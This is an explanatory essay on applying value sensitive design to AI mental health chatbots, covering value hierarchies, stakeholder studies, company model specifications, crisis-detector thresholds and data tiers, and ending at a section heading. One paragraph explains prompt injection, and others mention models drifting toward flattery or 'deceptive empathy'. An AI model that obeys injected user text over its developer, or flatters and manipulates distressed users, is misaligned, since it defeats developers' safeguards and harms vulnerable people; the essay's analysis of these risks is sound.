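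In *Investigating Employees' Concerns and Wishes Regarding Digital Stress Management Interventions*, Kerr, Naegelin and colleagues (2023) applied all three parts to a planned stress tool for office workers. For the conceptual part, they selected 24 publications from a literature search and drew five values from them: health and well-being, privacy, autonomy, identity and accountability.

Kerr and colleagues analysed 170 questionnaire responses from employees of one Swiss insurance company who had watched a short video about the tool. Each employee saw one of two versions, assigned at random. In one, the tool taught relaxation and similar techniques. In the other, it also estimated the user's stress from data such as heart activity, typing and mouse movements. Employees who saw the monitoring version were more concerned about privacy, with a median of 4.33 on a seven-point scale against 2.83.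 Employees under severe stress, who had the most to gain from the tool, worried more than others that it would add to their stress.

Seventy employees added comments in their own words, and some raised a value that the literature search had missed, which Kerr and colleagues call digital independence. These employees did not want another piece of technology in their lives, and one would have quit the job to avoid using the tool.

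The technical part concluded that users should be able to switch the monitoring off at any time and permanently delete their data, and that the employer should be required to offer a non-digital alternative. Kerr and colleagues did not build the tool, so it is unknown whether these features would satisfy the employees.

Employees minded being wrongly labelled as stressed more than they minded the software missing real stress, so Kerr and colleagues advise engineers to consider this when tuning the model's error rates. This is a reasonable way to set the threshold for a stress reading at work. It would be a poor guide for Ruth's app, where a missed case could mean a death, but it would be worth asking people who have lived through a suicidal crisis which error they mind more.

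### The values hierarchy

The hardest step is translating what people value into what engineers should build. Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, proposed in 2013 that designers set out this translation as a hierarchy, with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. A norm is a general instruction derived from a value, and a design requirement is a concrete, checkable property of the product.

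The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) describes a lecture in which Van de Poel used his standard example, housing for hens. The value is animal welfare. One norm under it is that a hen should have enough living space, and one requirement under that norm is at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen. Each step down the hierarchy adds detail for a particular setting. Each item also exists for the sake of the one above it, so the floor area is required for the sake of living space, and living space for the sake of welfare.

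The lower levels don't follow deductively from the higher ones, so van de Poel gives criteria for judging whether a translation is adequate. A norm must be an appropriate response to the value and sufficient to do it justice. A requirement must match the norm in the situations it covers, its goal and the means it prescribes. The hen example also shows how a translation can fail. A sheet of A4 paper covers about 620 square centimetres, so a farmer could meet the requirement exactly while critics deny that the hen has enough space.

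According to the institute's report of the lecture, the three-level diagram leaves out a step. Before writing norms, designers have to decide what the value means, which van de Poel calls conceptualisation. In an example from the ethicist Helen Nissenbaum, engineers protect privacy in a hospital's records by letting each member of staff open only certain fields. But if privacy means a person's control over information about themselves, the system should by default give access only to the patient. This is also the step at which a team should choose between the readings of autonomy in Ruth's case, because a team that skips it will adopt one of them without noticing.

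Van de Poel also suggests using the hierarchy to locate disagreements. Two people who disagree about whether Ruth's app should message her sister may agree on what autonomy is and differ only over the threshold. More evidence about error rates could then bring them closer, but it would do little if they disagreed about autonomy itself.

Someone in the audience asked whether a designer who cares about animal welfare should refuse to design a battery cage. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally, but said that his approach does not cover it. The same limit applies in mental health, where a team can derive excellent requirements for a chatbot that treats severe depression without considering whether a chatbot should treat it.

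### A framework for young people's mental health

Poulsen, Hickie and colleagues (2025), in *Personalised care, youth mental health, and digital technology*, specify the top two levels of the hierarchy, values and norms, for digital tools that tailor mental health care to young people. They draw three values from the literature (personalisation, empowerment and autonomy) and derive five norms from each.

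| Value | Norms, in shortened form |
|---|---|
| Personalisation | Collect and combine large datasets; personalise openly; follow the evidence; account for users' characteristics; don't interrupt users with too many requests for feedback |
| Empowerment | Support self-management and diagnosis; support shared decisions and communication with clinicians; account for social and economic barriers; accommodate different levels of empowerment; support responsibility, reflection and skills |
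| Autonomy | Address limits on capacity; support choice and users' own goals and values; avoid persuasion, pressure and digital addiction; protect personal data; explain benefits and support informed decisions |

Some of these norms compete. For example, a company that collects large datasets to personalise its product has more private data to protect. Poulsen and colleagues describe several such tensions but don't say how to resolve them because they think the answer depends on the product and its users. They also describe the framework as a prototype based only on conceptual work, with empirical investigation still to come.

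They try the norms on two planned products, an app with a wearable device for tracking sleep and a chatbot that gives personalised guidance on mental health care. For the sleep app, they apply the norm on self-management by using the phone's light sensor, because light affects sleep, and by surveying users about work and other social influences on their bedtime. If the intended users had impaired vision, meeting the norm on capacity would require adjustable text and speech output.

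Two of the other translations look weaker by van de Poel's criteria. The sleep app would work with common wearables, such as a Fitbit or an Apple Watch, to account for economic barriers, but this does not help a young person who can afford neither. The app would also reward small improvements in capability or increased use, to accommodate different levels of empowerment. Rewarding increased use conflicts with the same framework's norm on digital addiction, and a team would miss this if it checked each requirement only against its own norm.

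Poulsen and colleagues also score three existing products. Two of the researchers independently gave each product one point for every norm it showed some evidence of following, then settled their differences by discussion. They looked at documents such as privacy policies, at published evaluations and at the products in use. Mello, an app for young people who struggle with rumination and worry, scored 13 out of 15. Earkick, a chatbot, scored 12, and Mentat AI, an app that uses cognitive behavioural therapy techniques, scored 10.

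Mentat AI had the lowest total score but was the only app to earn the point for avoiding persuasion, pressure and digital addiction. During sign-up it repeatedly tells users not to disregard or delay professional advice because of the app, and it offers several activities and asks which ones they want to hear more about. Both features leave users some freedom, but neither shows that people can easily stop using the app. A point on this scale means that the raters found a relevant feature, but nobody asked users whether they felt pressured.

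### One chain worked to the end

Poulsen and colleagues base the norm against persuasion, pressure and digital addiction on three points from the literature. Health technology can push people towards things they don't want, such as more exercise, regardless of their own goals. Young people in treatment value strategies that minimise pressure. Digital addiction is more common and more severe among young people.

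In the table below, the value and the norm come from Poulsen and colleagues. The requirements, tests and pass marks are illustrations for a sleep app like Ruth's, and no company is known to use them. The third requirement adapts a worked example from *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from IoF2020, a European project on farming technology. In that example, a system that fosters autonomy always shows users their options with the pros and cons of each.

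| Step | Content | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Autonomy | Poulsen and colleagues |
| Norm | Avoid persuasion, pressure and digital addiction | Poulsen and colleagues |
| Requirement 1 | When a user says goodbye and has shown no sign of danger, the app closes the conversation in its next reply, without a question, a new topic or any expression of disappointment | Illustrative |
| Test 1 | Send 300 differently worded goodbyes and have two people check every reply; pass if none breaks the rule | Illustrative |
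| Requirement 2 | The app sends only reminders that the user has scheduled, and never mentions missed days or lost rewards | Illustrative |
| Test 2 | Leave the app unused on several phones for 30 days, some with reminders scheduled and some without, and log every message; pass if no unscheduled message arrives and no reminder breaks the rule | Illustrative |
| Requirement 3 | Each time the app recommends an activity, it also shows an alternative and the option of doing neither, with a drawback of each | Illustrative |
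| Test 3 | After a week, ask 60 users whether they felt free to refuse and what else they could have chosen; pass if 54 felt free and can name an alternative | Illustrative |

The first test uses 300 goodbyes so that a perfect result would be good evidence that the app breaks the rule less than 1% of the time, provided that real users say goodbye in roughly the ways the testers did. An app that broke the rule in one goodbye out of every hundred would have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of giving 300 clean replies in a row. The same app would give 20 clean replies in a row about four times out of five, so a test of that size would prove very little.

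The requirements must also match the norm's intended scope. Taken literally, a norm against persuasion would stop an app from encouraging a depressed person to go for a walk, which is an ordinary part of treatment. The example in the literature is about persuasion that ignores a person's own goals, so encouragement towards a goal the user has chosen should be acceptable. The first requirement makes an exception for danger because an app that let Ruth leave without a word after she had mentioned suicide would follow the rule but defeat its purpose.

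Even together, the requirements are probably not enough to prevent overuse. They remove features that might encourage it, but an app could pass all three tests and still have users who cannot stop using it. Checking for this would require following users for months.

An app that passes its tests may also fail them later. Umbrello and van de Poel warn that a system that learns can lose the values its designers built in. They imagine a tax office whose software learns to pick out suspicious returns. Its engineers remove ethnicity from the data, and then postcodes because these can stand in for ethnicity, but the software may still come to behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote. If the company behind Ruth's app retrained its model on users' ratings, and users happened to rate warm, lingering farewells highly, the app could stop meeting the first requirement without anyone deciding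 to drop it. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore extend value sensitive design to a product's whole life, which here would mean repeating the tests after every change to the model.

### How researchers apply the method to AI

Few published studies repeat the design cycle. Cociancig and Heuer (2026), in *Toward a Clearer Process for Value Sensitive Artificial Intelligence*, searched one large database for studies from 2000 to 2024 with "value sensitive design" in the abstract. They found 474 and kept the 37 that applied the unaltered method to an AI system. Of these, 21 carried out all three kinds of investigation, but only one reported repeating any of them. Researchers on the other studies may have made revisions they didn't write up. But if they made only one pass, they didn't revise their requirements based on how well those requirements worked.

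Autonomy was the most frequent of the 13 standard values, appearing in 17 of the 37 studies, followed by privacy in 15. No study treated universal usability, the ability of all kinds of people to use a system, as a value in its own right, although some addressed inclusiveness in part by dealing with fairness or bias. This is a serious gap for mental health because an app cannot help people who are unable to read, afford or operate it, however well it respects their autonomy.

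Cociancig and Heuer also found that researchers rarely explain how they turned values into requirements, and that they use much the same procedure whatever the type of AI. Only one of the 37 studies mentions generative AI, so there is little evidence of how the method works for the kind of system that most people now use for emotional support.

A proposed study of a psychotherapy chatbot illustrates a better approach. The researchers first examine and record their own values, because a team that asks everyone else about values usually leaves its own unstated. They hold an internal workshop to identify the people affected, then interview users about what matters to them. Focus groups, for example of psychotherapists, then discuss features such as personalisation, data storage and the chatbot's emotional responsiveness, which may reveal conflicts with what the users wanted. The researchers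 build a prototype from both sets of findings, compare it with an existing psychotherapy chatbot, revise it and repeat all three investigations.

The plan would correct the two most common faults, which are hidden assumptions and designing in a single pass without revision. The workshop is a weak point, because any group the research team doesn't think of then will also be left out of the later stages. Comparison with an existing chatbot is also less informative if that chatbot is poor. For example, if both products keep people using them longer than they need to, the comparison won't reveal the problem.

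Long, Novak and Walsh (2025) looked more broadly in *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, counting health studies that used elements of the method even if they never named it. Nine of 819 articles qualified. Most dealt with individual or professional values, such as trust and autonomy, and few with justice or equity. Six of the studies identified values, but only two reached a prototype.

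### What people ask for

Practitioners mostly want AI to work under their supervision. Alotaibi and Sas (2026) interviewed 18 British counsellors and psychotherapists for *There is a Place for it*, after showing them a short presentation on AI and a scenario about software that detects depression. The practitioners welcomed help with gathering information, tracking symptoms between sessions and suggesting treatment. They strongly resisted software that diagnoses on its own, which some feared would reduce a client to a label. One pointed out that software with only a client's words would miss that the client was crying while writing "I'm happy".

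Their requests are specific enough to become requirements. Twelve of the 18 worried about how companies store and secure personal data, and 11 suggested protections for their own notes. Six wanted training data from diverse populations and interfaces that suit users' needs. Three asked for a clear, non-technical explanation of the software's decisions, and one of them wanted to see the pathway from a symptom to a recommendation. Alotaibi and Sas caution that these counts do not measure importance, since the interviews were open-ended and someone who didn't mention a subject may still care about it.

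Other requests would help the therapist but somewhat reduce the client's freedom. One practitioner liked a diary shared with the clinician because it "holds the client a bit more accountable". Three suggested game-like features, such as a growing tree, to keep clients engaged. Clients might well find these helpful, but a shared diary can also feel like surveillance, which the Swiss employees feared from their managers. A tree that grows with use is also close to the kind of reward that the second illustrative requirement limits.

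Young people also prefer humans when the problem is serious. In eMHIC's *Developing Responsible AI for the Mental Health of Young People*, Caroline Figueroa, who helped organise the January 2026 workshop, reports preliminary findings from six co-design sessions with Dutch participants aged 12 to 25 who were in contact with professional youth workers. They were sceptical of chatbots as therapists but thought they could be useful for finding information, learning skills and having fun. They wanted a chatbot to adapt to their personality and send short messages in a professional tone, but they were wary of telling it anything private.

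They also named loneliness as one of the problems for which apps are most needed, but worried that lonely people would become dependent on the apps. A designer cannot address both the need and the worry by adding or removing a single feature. One possible answer is a chatbot that helps lonely people contact others without trying to be their friend, but the designer would have to test whether lonely users want that.

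Surveys reach more people but give them less room to explain. Long and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Götzl and colleagues examined views of a planned AI mental health app through a focus group of eight young people, interviews with five experts and an online survey of 666 people. The young people were open to AI and to sharing data, provided they could see what the app was doing and control how it was personalised. They may have been more open than the Dutch participants because the Dutch sessions were about a chatbot to confide in.

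These people discussed AI largely in the abstract. In *Expert and Interdisciplinary Analysis of AI-Driven Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, Moylan and Doherty (2025) instead had eight professionals, ranging from psychologists to crisis-line volunteers, carry out tasks with Wysa, which is made for mental health, and Replika, which is sold mainly as a companion. The professionals judged some replies likely to cause harm, found the care generic and saw a risk of dependence and manipulation. Their trust in both products was medium to low. It did not differ significantly between the two, but with so few raters only a very large difference would have been statistically significant.

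The professionals who tried the products were more hostile than those who discussed a scenario. Hands-on use may have exposed faults that are not apparent in a presentation. But the two groups also differed in profession and country, and the British practitioners had volunteered knowing that the subject was AI, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Design teams can still easily include hands-on testing, because a few crisis workers can try a prototype in an afternoon.

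Each sample leaves out people the product would affect. Alotaibi and Sas interviewed no clients. They recruited only members of one professional association who said they were familiar with AI mental health tools, and 16 of the 18 were women. The Dutch sessions reached young people who already had a youth worker, and probably missed the most isolated. Kerr and colleagues surveyed people with office jobs at a single firm. The nine studies that Long and colleagues reviewed come mainly from the United States and Western Europe. Figueroa adds that developers especially leave out young people who are poor, from ethnic minorities or LGBTQIA+.

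These studies also leave out people in the middle of a crisis, for good ethical reasons. Researchers could instead recruit people who have come through a crisis, people who gave up on a chatbot, and relatives who have received an alert. Otherwise, a team designing Ruth's app would hear from her therapist and contented users but not from anyone who had been in her position.

### Objections and replies

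Critics say that translating values into requirements is subjective. Two teams could start from autonomy and the same interviews and arrive at different rules about notifications, and neither could prove the other wrong. Defenders largely accept this, since van de Poel's hierarchy was never meant as a deduction. They reply that writing down each step lets outsiders see the designers' choices and hold them to account. Cociancig and Heuer also recommend checking the translations by comparing the design with existing systems or getting feedback on mock-ups. This would catch requirements that don't work in practice, but people would still disagree about which of two workable requirements better serves autonomy.

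The method also has no rule for ranking values when they conflict, and some researchers complain that it lacks an "ethical yardstick". Friedman and her co-author David Hendry chose not to adopt a moral theory because they consider moral discourse "rife with disagreement", and they see the resulting flexibility as a strength. When values conflict, they advise people to look for action they can agree on, or else to pause until they reach a consensus. A company can follow that advice before launch by delaying the release. But the software can't wait for a consensus when Ruth is writing to it at two in the morning, so people have to settle how it will handle such conflicts beforehand.

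In a chapter abstract on the Delft Design for Values Institute's site, Van de Poel treats a value conflict as a choice in which different values favour different designs. He draws on a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. If three or more designs are ranked from best to worst on each value, the theorem implies that no method of combining those rankings into a single order can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is that no single value always determines the order. Designers can therefore use a general formula only if they relax a condition or add information, such as how much better one design is than another.

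Sometimes a new design eases the conflict. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* retells van de Poel's example of the Oosterschelde, a Dutch sea inlet that engineers first planned to dam against floods. The dam would have destroyed the saltwater ecosystem, so they instead built a barrier that closes only in severe weather, which protects the land and keeps the water salty. An advance directive for Ruth would help in a similar way, by reducing the number of nights on which her safety and her wishes conflict.

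Umbrello and van de Poel distinguish between values a product should promote and values it must respect. Designers treat the first as goals to achieve as far as possible and the second as limits the product may not cross. A mental health app could then promote well-being as much as it can without deceiving or manipulating anyone, even if doing so would raise mood scores. The distinction does not resolve conflicts between two limits.

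Poulsen and colleagues also suggest that future research could place one value, such as health or well-being, above the rest and judge the others by how well they serve it. That would settle many disputes but greatly weaken autonomy. If autonomy mattered only as a means to health, a patient's refusal could be overridden whenever somebody could show that this would improve the patient's health, whereas medical ethics gives competent patients more protection.

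A third criticism, which the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits made in 2011, concerns the step from "is" to "ought": the fact that interviewees want something does not mean that designers should provide it. The practitioner who hoped to make clients more accountable, for example, may be mistaken about what clients are owed. Umbrello and van de Poel agree that stakeholders may value things that have no ethical importance and fail to mention things that do. They therefore add principles that apply regardless of the interview findings, such as respect for human autonomy and the prevention of harm, and treat the choice of values as a moral judgment informed by evidence.

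That reply is logically sound. The finding that many users don't know who reads their messages supports a requirement only when combined with the principle that they ought to know, and a team that states this principle commits no fallacy. When someone asked van de Poel in his lecture how such principles can be justified, he answered that we appeal to further values until we reach something fundamental or a set of values that support each other. This leaves the team that picks the principles with a good deal of power, which is a strong reason to follow Cociancig and Heuer's advice that researchers declare their own values first.

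### A formal standard

IEEE 7000, a standard published in 2021 by the engineers' association IEEE, formalizes a similar sequence with set tasks and records. A project team describes the system and its setting, identifies and ranks the values at stake, and derives what the standard calls ethical value requirements. It then checks the design for the risk of not meeting those requirements and keeps affected people informed. The team records its values in a register so that somebody can later trace a feature back to the value behind it.

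The standard differs most from value sensitive design in its use of moral theory. Friedman and Hendry adopt none, while teams following IEEE 7000 look for values by asking what consequences the product would have, how it would affect people's character and which duties it touches. Bednar and Spiekermann (2022), in *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, studied this kind of questioning and concluded that designers should use several theories, because different theories lead people to see different things in the same technology. Spiekermann also helped develop the standard. For Ruth's app, questions about consequences would bring up the risk of suicide, questions about duties would bring up the promise of confidentiality, and questions about character might bring up whether she is gradually losing the habit of turning to friends.

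A register would make subjective translations of values into requirements easier to challenge, because an auditor could ask why the app sends reminders and expect a documented answer. Ranking the values would still be a matter of judgment. The standard is also voluntary. Because it governs how a company works, a team could complete every task correctly and still set a bad threshold for alerting Ruth's sister.

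## How built systems carry the principles

A threshold for alerting Ruth's sister has no effect until engineers build it into the software, and how reliably the app applies it depends on where they put it. The rule that an app should let people leave when they say goodbye could go in several places. A scripted app can only use the closing line a writer has given it. With a language model, developers can state the rule in the system prompt, train the model on short farewells, have a second program check replies before the user sees them, or add a button that ends the conversation whatever the model has written. They can also limit what the app remembers, so that it can't bring up things people told it earlier when they try to leave.

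### Scripts

According to Woebot Health, clinicians reviewed every line that writers composed for Woebot, its scripted app, which closed in 2025. For programs with a clinical purpose, the company also rated the lines for treatment fidelity, meaning how closely the interactions as a whole resembled the best evidence-based treatment. The conversation followed a large decision tree modelled on how clinicians approach a problem.

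Machine learning only helped to choose the branch. Classifiers, programs that learn from labelled examples to sort text into categories, interpreted what the user typed. They had to recognise, among other things, the user's problem (such as relationships, sleep or money worries), what the user was doing at the time, and whether the user had stopped following the prompts (Woebot Health, 2024). Scientific American wrote that bots of this kind "can't go totally off the rails". A classifier's error could send someone to the wrong passage, but it could not produce an unapproved sentence.

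Clinicians can approve every line of a script without reviewing every conversation it can produce. A script with five branches at each of ten turns would have 5^10 routes, nearly ten million, too many for anyone to read. A line about taking small steps might suit a user who slept badly but hurt one whose mother has just died. Alison Darcy, the psychologist who founded Woebot, said that when the software could not identify a user's problem with high confidence, it told the user so and offered a technique that suits most problems. This precaution did not help when the software misidentified a problem with high confidence.

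Darcy also published a set of "core beliefs" that constrained the design. Woebot was to ask users how they felt and never infer their mood from their words without their knowledge, because being told how you feel can be disempowering. It was also never to persuade users to change if they didn't want to. A clinician can check a script against the second rule by striking out any line that pressures the user. Some lines would still call for judgment, because Darcy also wanted Woebot to be engaging after seeing how many people abandon self-guided therapy programmes.

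Woebot Health tested a language model in a registered study, BUILD, which it described as comparing a reduced set of the Woebot app's features with and without the model. But in July 2023 the company said that this research was exploratory and that people still wrote all the text users saw.

Nobody can review all of a language model's replies in advance, so developers can only test a sample of them. As with the 300 test goodbyes, a perfect result doesn't rule out rare failures. After 3,000 test conversations without a failure, the true failure rate could still be close to one in 1,000, or nearly 1,000 failures a day in a service with a million daily conversations. With a script, a reviewer who finds a bad line can delete it and know that it will never appear again.

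Predictable behaviour can still be bad. Steigerwald, Burghardt and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems in Text-Based Online Counselling*, mention Tess, a support chatbot that ends the session when a user expresses suicidal intent. A company could apply that rule without error and still leave every user in danger without support.

### Standing instructions

Companies that build on another firm's model usually begin with the system prompt. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot from the American company Spring Health. Its instructions emphasise emotional safety and a non-directive manner, and tell the model to avoid diagnosis and prescriptive advice. Such instructions are in ordinary language, so an ethicist or a patient representative can read them and object.

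An instruction to a model makes a behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it. The model receives the user's messages as text alongside the developer's instructions, so a message worded like an instruction can lead it to disregard what the developer wrote. This problem is known as prompt injection. For this reason, Liu and Liu (2026), in *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, regard safeguards on personal health models as ways to reduce risk, not guarantees.

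They also describe a failure that is harder to notice. A young person sends a sleep log and asks what their score on a clinical questionnaire means. The developer has instructed the model to coach people on sleep and leave questionnaires to clinicians, so the model declines to interpret the score and gives sleep advice. But the model bases that advice on the whole conversation, including the score, and may tailor it to a diagnosis it was not supposed to make. To prevent this reliably, the developer has to remove or mask the score before the model processes the request.

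A start-up's instructions also rank below those of the company that trained the model. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their own products within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. The start-up behind an app like Ruth's could tell the model to be a patient listener, but OpenAI's limits on that role would still apply.

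### Training and the companies' behaviour documents

Training changes the model itself, so its effects last even when a system prompt is missing or badly written. Developers can give the model examples to imitate. Steigerwald and colleagues cite ChatCounsellor, whose developers trained an open model on 8,000 counselling transcripts. Developers can also write criteria for scoring the model's answers during training, such as "the reply responds to what the person said before it gives a phone number".

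Both methods can teach a model more than the developer intended. Transcripts reflect the particular clients included and the habits of their counsellors, and rating warm answers highly can encourage flattery. No one can read the learned rule directly from the model afterwards.

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document on how they want their models to behave. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) aimed to "maximize users' autonomy" and their ability to customise the tool, as far as was safe and feasible. A year later, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America explains that human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, while care includes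 attending to the circumstances of everyone affected and following professional norms.

The new wording moves OpenAI from treating autonomy as freedom from interference towards the supported agency that Anderson and colleagues recommend. The change may matter less in practice, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and effect.

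Mowshowitz quotes passages about users who may later regret what they ask for. The model may raise overlooked consequences and help the user reflect, for instance before they send an angry email. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". In Ruth's case, the model would be allowed to ask whether she will still want secrecy in the morning, but not to assume that she won't. This doesn't settle what should happen if she is in immediate danger, when minimising harm and facilitating agency conflict. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on hard cases. OpenAI also dropped or shortened passages on kindness and loving humanity when it retired most of its guidance on style. Mowshowitz considers this a mistake because those passages weren't about style.

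Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) in January 2026 and uses it in training. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. It also contains some firm rules, one of which bears on intelligibility. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz quotes a provision that Claude must never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know, even while playing another character. A company could present Claude as a therapist with a human name, but Claude would still have to admit to being an AI if a user sincerely asked. This rule is easy to test, unlike an instruction to care about someone's long-term good.

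These documents are good evidence of the companies' intentions but only weak evidence of how their models behave. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always match the constitution. OpenAI likewise acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news item based on a Reuters report. Outsiders can still use the published documents to hold the companies to their stated intentions.

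OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT recognises and responds to distress. OpenAI updated the default model on 3 October 2025 and reports 65 to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its own standard for desired behaviour. The company also introduced a benchmark for emotional reliance, which gave its engineers a way to measure progress on a problem that user ratings may hide.

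In August 2026, OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* announced additions to its Model Spec on relating appropriately to teenagers and being clear about the model's capabilities and limits. In October, OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering for people on the free and cheapest plans, according to *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, Releasebot's collection of the company's announcements. The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans did not change. That month, the child safety group Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens and found failures in five areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026).

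### Crisis detectors

Many developers back up the chatbot's model with a separate classifier that scores each message for signs of danger. If the score passes a threshold, the system may show a crisis line number, send a fixed reply or alert a member of staff. Engineers can test the classifier on its own and change its threshold in minutes without retraining the chatbot.

Two figures describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real crises it flags, and specificity is the share of other conversations it correctly leaves alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 of 10,000 conversations are crises and that the detector has 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity. It catches 19 of the 20. It also flags 2% of the other 9,980, which is about 200 false alarms. The share of alerts that are justified is

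(0.95 × 0.002) / (0.95 × 0.002 + 0.02 × 0.998) ≈ 0.087,

or fewer than one in eleven. As in the earlier example of messages like Ruth's, most alerts are false, even though both accuracy figures sound excellent.

Moving the threshold exchanges one kind of error for the other. The figures in this table are also invented.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Crises caught | Crises missed | False alarms |
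|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 99.8% | 16 | 4 | about 20 |
| Middle | 95% | 98% | 19 | 1 | about 200 |
| Low | 100% | 90% | 20 | 0 | about 1,000 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds three more people in crisis, with about 60 extra false alarms for each. Lowering it from middle to low finds one more person and adds about 800 false alarms. Whether the low threshold is worth using depends on what an alarm does. If it displays a phone number, 800 people see a number they don't need. If it sends their messages to a stranger, they lose their privacy, and if it sends the police, some of them may be seriously harmed.

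A company can therefore use several thresholds. Ruth's app could show a crisis line at a low score and send the conversation to a trained person at a higher one, and only that person could decide to contact her sister. Liu and Liu recommend conservative thresholds for high-risk products, along with clear escalation criteria and regular review by mental health professionals. Conservative thresholds presumably mean accepting more false alarms.

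False alarms also add up for each user. With 98% specificity, someone who has one ordinary conversation a week has a 65% chance of at least one false alarm within a year (1 − 0.98^52), if the errors are independent. They probably are not, because a person who is grieving, or who jokes darkly, will set off the detector repeatedly while others never do. That person may well learn to avoid certain words, which would make the app less likely to detect real danger later.

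In Spring Health's pilot, 125 American adults with at least mild anxiety or depression used the chatbot for two weeks between September and November 2025. A detector set to high sensitivity checked for harm to the user, to others or from others. Every alert went to a clinician, who read the transcript within two hours. Ten people (8%) triggered an alert, and none of them needed a phone call. None of the five people whose alerts concerned self-harm had expressed suicidal thoughts; they were people who had mentioned death in other contexts, such as a panic attack or a loved one, or who felt like a burden.

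The company had excluded anyone with thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks, so there may have been no crises to detect. The pilot therefore gives some idea of the false alarms but provides almost no evidence about sensitivity, especially as clinicians reviewed only the transcripts the detector had flagged. If transcripts were flagged at the same rate in a service with 100,000 users, its clinicians would receive about 570 a day. Ordinary users might set off fewer alarms, because Spring Health paid participants to use the chatbot for an hour a week, but they would also include people in danger.

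A correct alert can still lead to a poor response. Some of the interviewees felt rejected when safety measures cut them off, and Steigerwald and colleagues say Replika's users can find such interruptions frustrating.

### Memory and data settings

Data settings can offer the firmest guarantee, because nobody can leak, sell or subpoena a conversation that the company never kept. The guarantee weakens once the company keeps any data. Encryption protects messages on their way to the server, but Steigerwald and colleagues point out that the software has to decrypt them to compose a reply. Even without the text, login times can reveal how often someone is in crisis.

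Memory also affects how the chatbot behaves. The updated Model Spec includes several pages on using information about a user. As Mowshowitz summarises them, the model should adapt to the user's history without overgeneralising from it or revealing private information, and should do this silently or naturally where possible. Using the history silently makes the conversation smoother, but it conflicts with intelligibility. Ruth might get a cautious answer about sleeping pills because of something she wrote a month ago, and have no way of knowing why.

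Liu and Liu propose sorting what people write into four tiers, each with its own rules, which is more fine-grained than a single consent form at sign-up.

| Tier | Consent | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| General health questions | The general terms at sign-up | Records for a limited period that users can adjust |
| Mental health disclosures outside a crisis | A short extra request before the company keeps or reuses them | Nothing routinely if the user declines, apart from a brief, restricted safety copy |
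| Crisis content | No request before help arrives | Only what a safety audit, authorised review or the law requires, then deletion |
| Long-term personal histories | Explicit permission, which the user must renew | Nothing unless the user actively renews |

The software has to process a message to determine how sensitive it is, so Liu and Liu let it classify each message under the sign-up consent, without storing the message, and then apply the tier's rules. If a user ignores the extra consent request, the conversation continues and the company does not routinely keep anything. This is a sensible default because someone in distress should not have to study a form to keep talking. General consent at sign-up also does not allow the company to pass data to advertisers or data brokers.

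The third tier depends on a crisis detector, so the detector's mistakes affect which conversations it covers. At the middle threshold in the earlier example, about 200 of every 10,000 conversations would wrongly fall under the crisis rules, and the company could keep them for a safety audit without asking the users. In a real crisis such as Ruth's, the design prioritises help, but it would allow the company to share her messages only for emergency interventions that the law authorises or requires. Whether the app could tell her sister would therefore depend on where Ruth lives.

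Deletion is also limited, because a company can erase logs, profiles and summaries but cannot yet verifiably remove what a model has learned in training. Liu and Liu would keep sensitive conversations out of training unless the user explicitly agrees, and would tell users about this limit. They accept that the scheme suits products made for health better than general-purpose chatbots, which would have to scan every conversation to find the sensitive ones, creating another privacy problem. Nobody has tested the scheme. Liu and Liu want trials with people who are distressed, disabled or unused to technology, to measure whether participants understand the choices and how many give up.

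### The interface

Buttons, labels and menus behave the same way every time, so they give an app that runs on a language model some of the reliability of a script. A permanent button for reaching a person is available even when the model fails to detect that the user needs one. A menu offering three kinds of help keeps all three open to the user regardless of the model's output. But an interface can only guarantee that these features are present. People stop reading a warning that appears in every conversation, and a button for human help is useless at night if nobody answers.

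Liu and Liu prefer prompts that grow stronger as risk rises, rather than the same interruptions for everyone. They also want adjustable reading levels, optional checks of understanding, and a dashboard where users can inspect and delete what the system has inferred about them. Users should be safe even if they never find the dashboard. Decisions that seem purely technical can also exclude people. Spring Health built its pilot app only for Apple's iOS, which shut out anyone with another kind of phone.

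The interface may also contradict the model's replies, as when a label says the product is not a therapist but the replies sound like a therapist's. Liu and Liu use the term "deceptive empathy" for language that builds a sense of alliance while obscuring the system's lack of professional accountability. A label is unlikely to outweigh weeks of such replies, so a team that wants users to understand the product's role has to change the replies as well.

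### Copewell, a system that combines several layers

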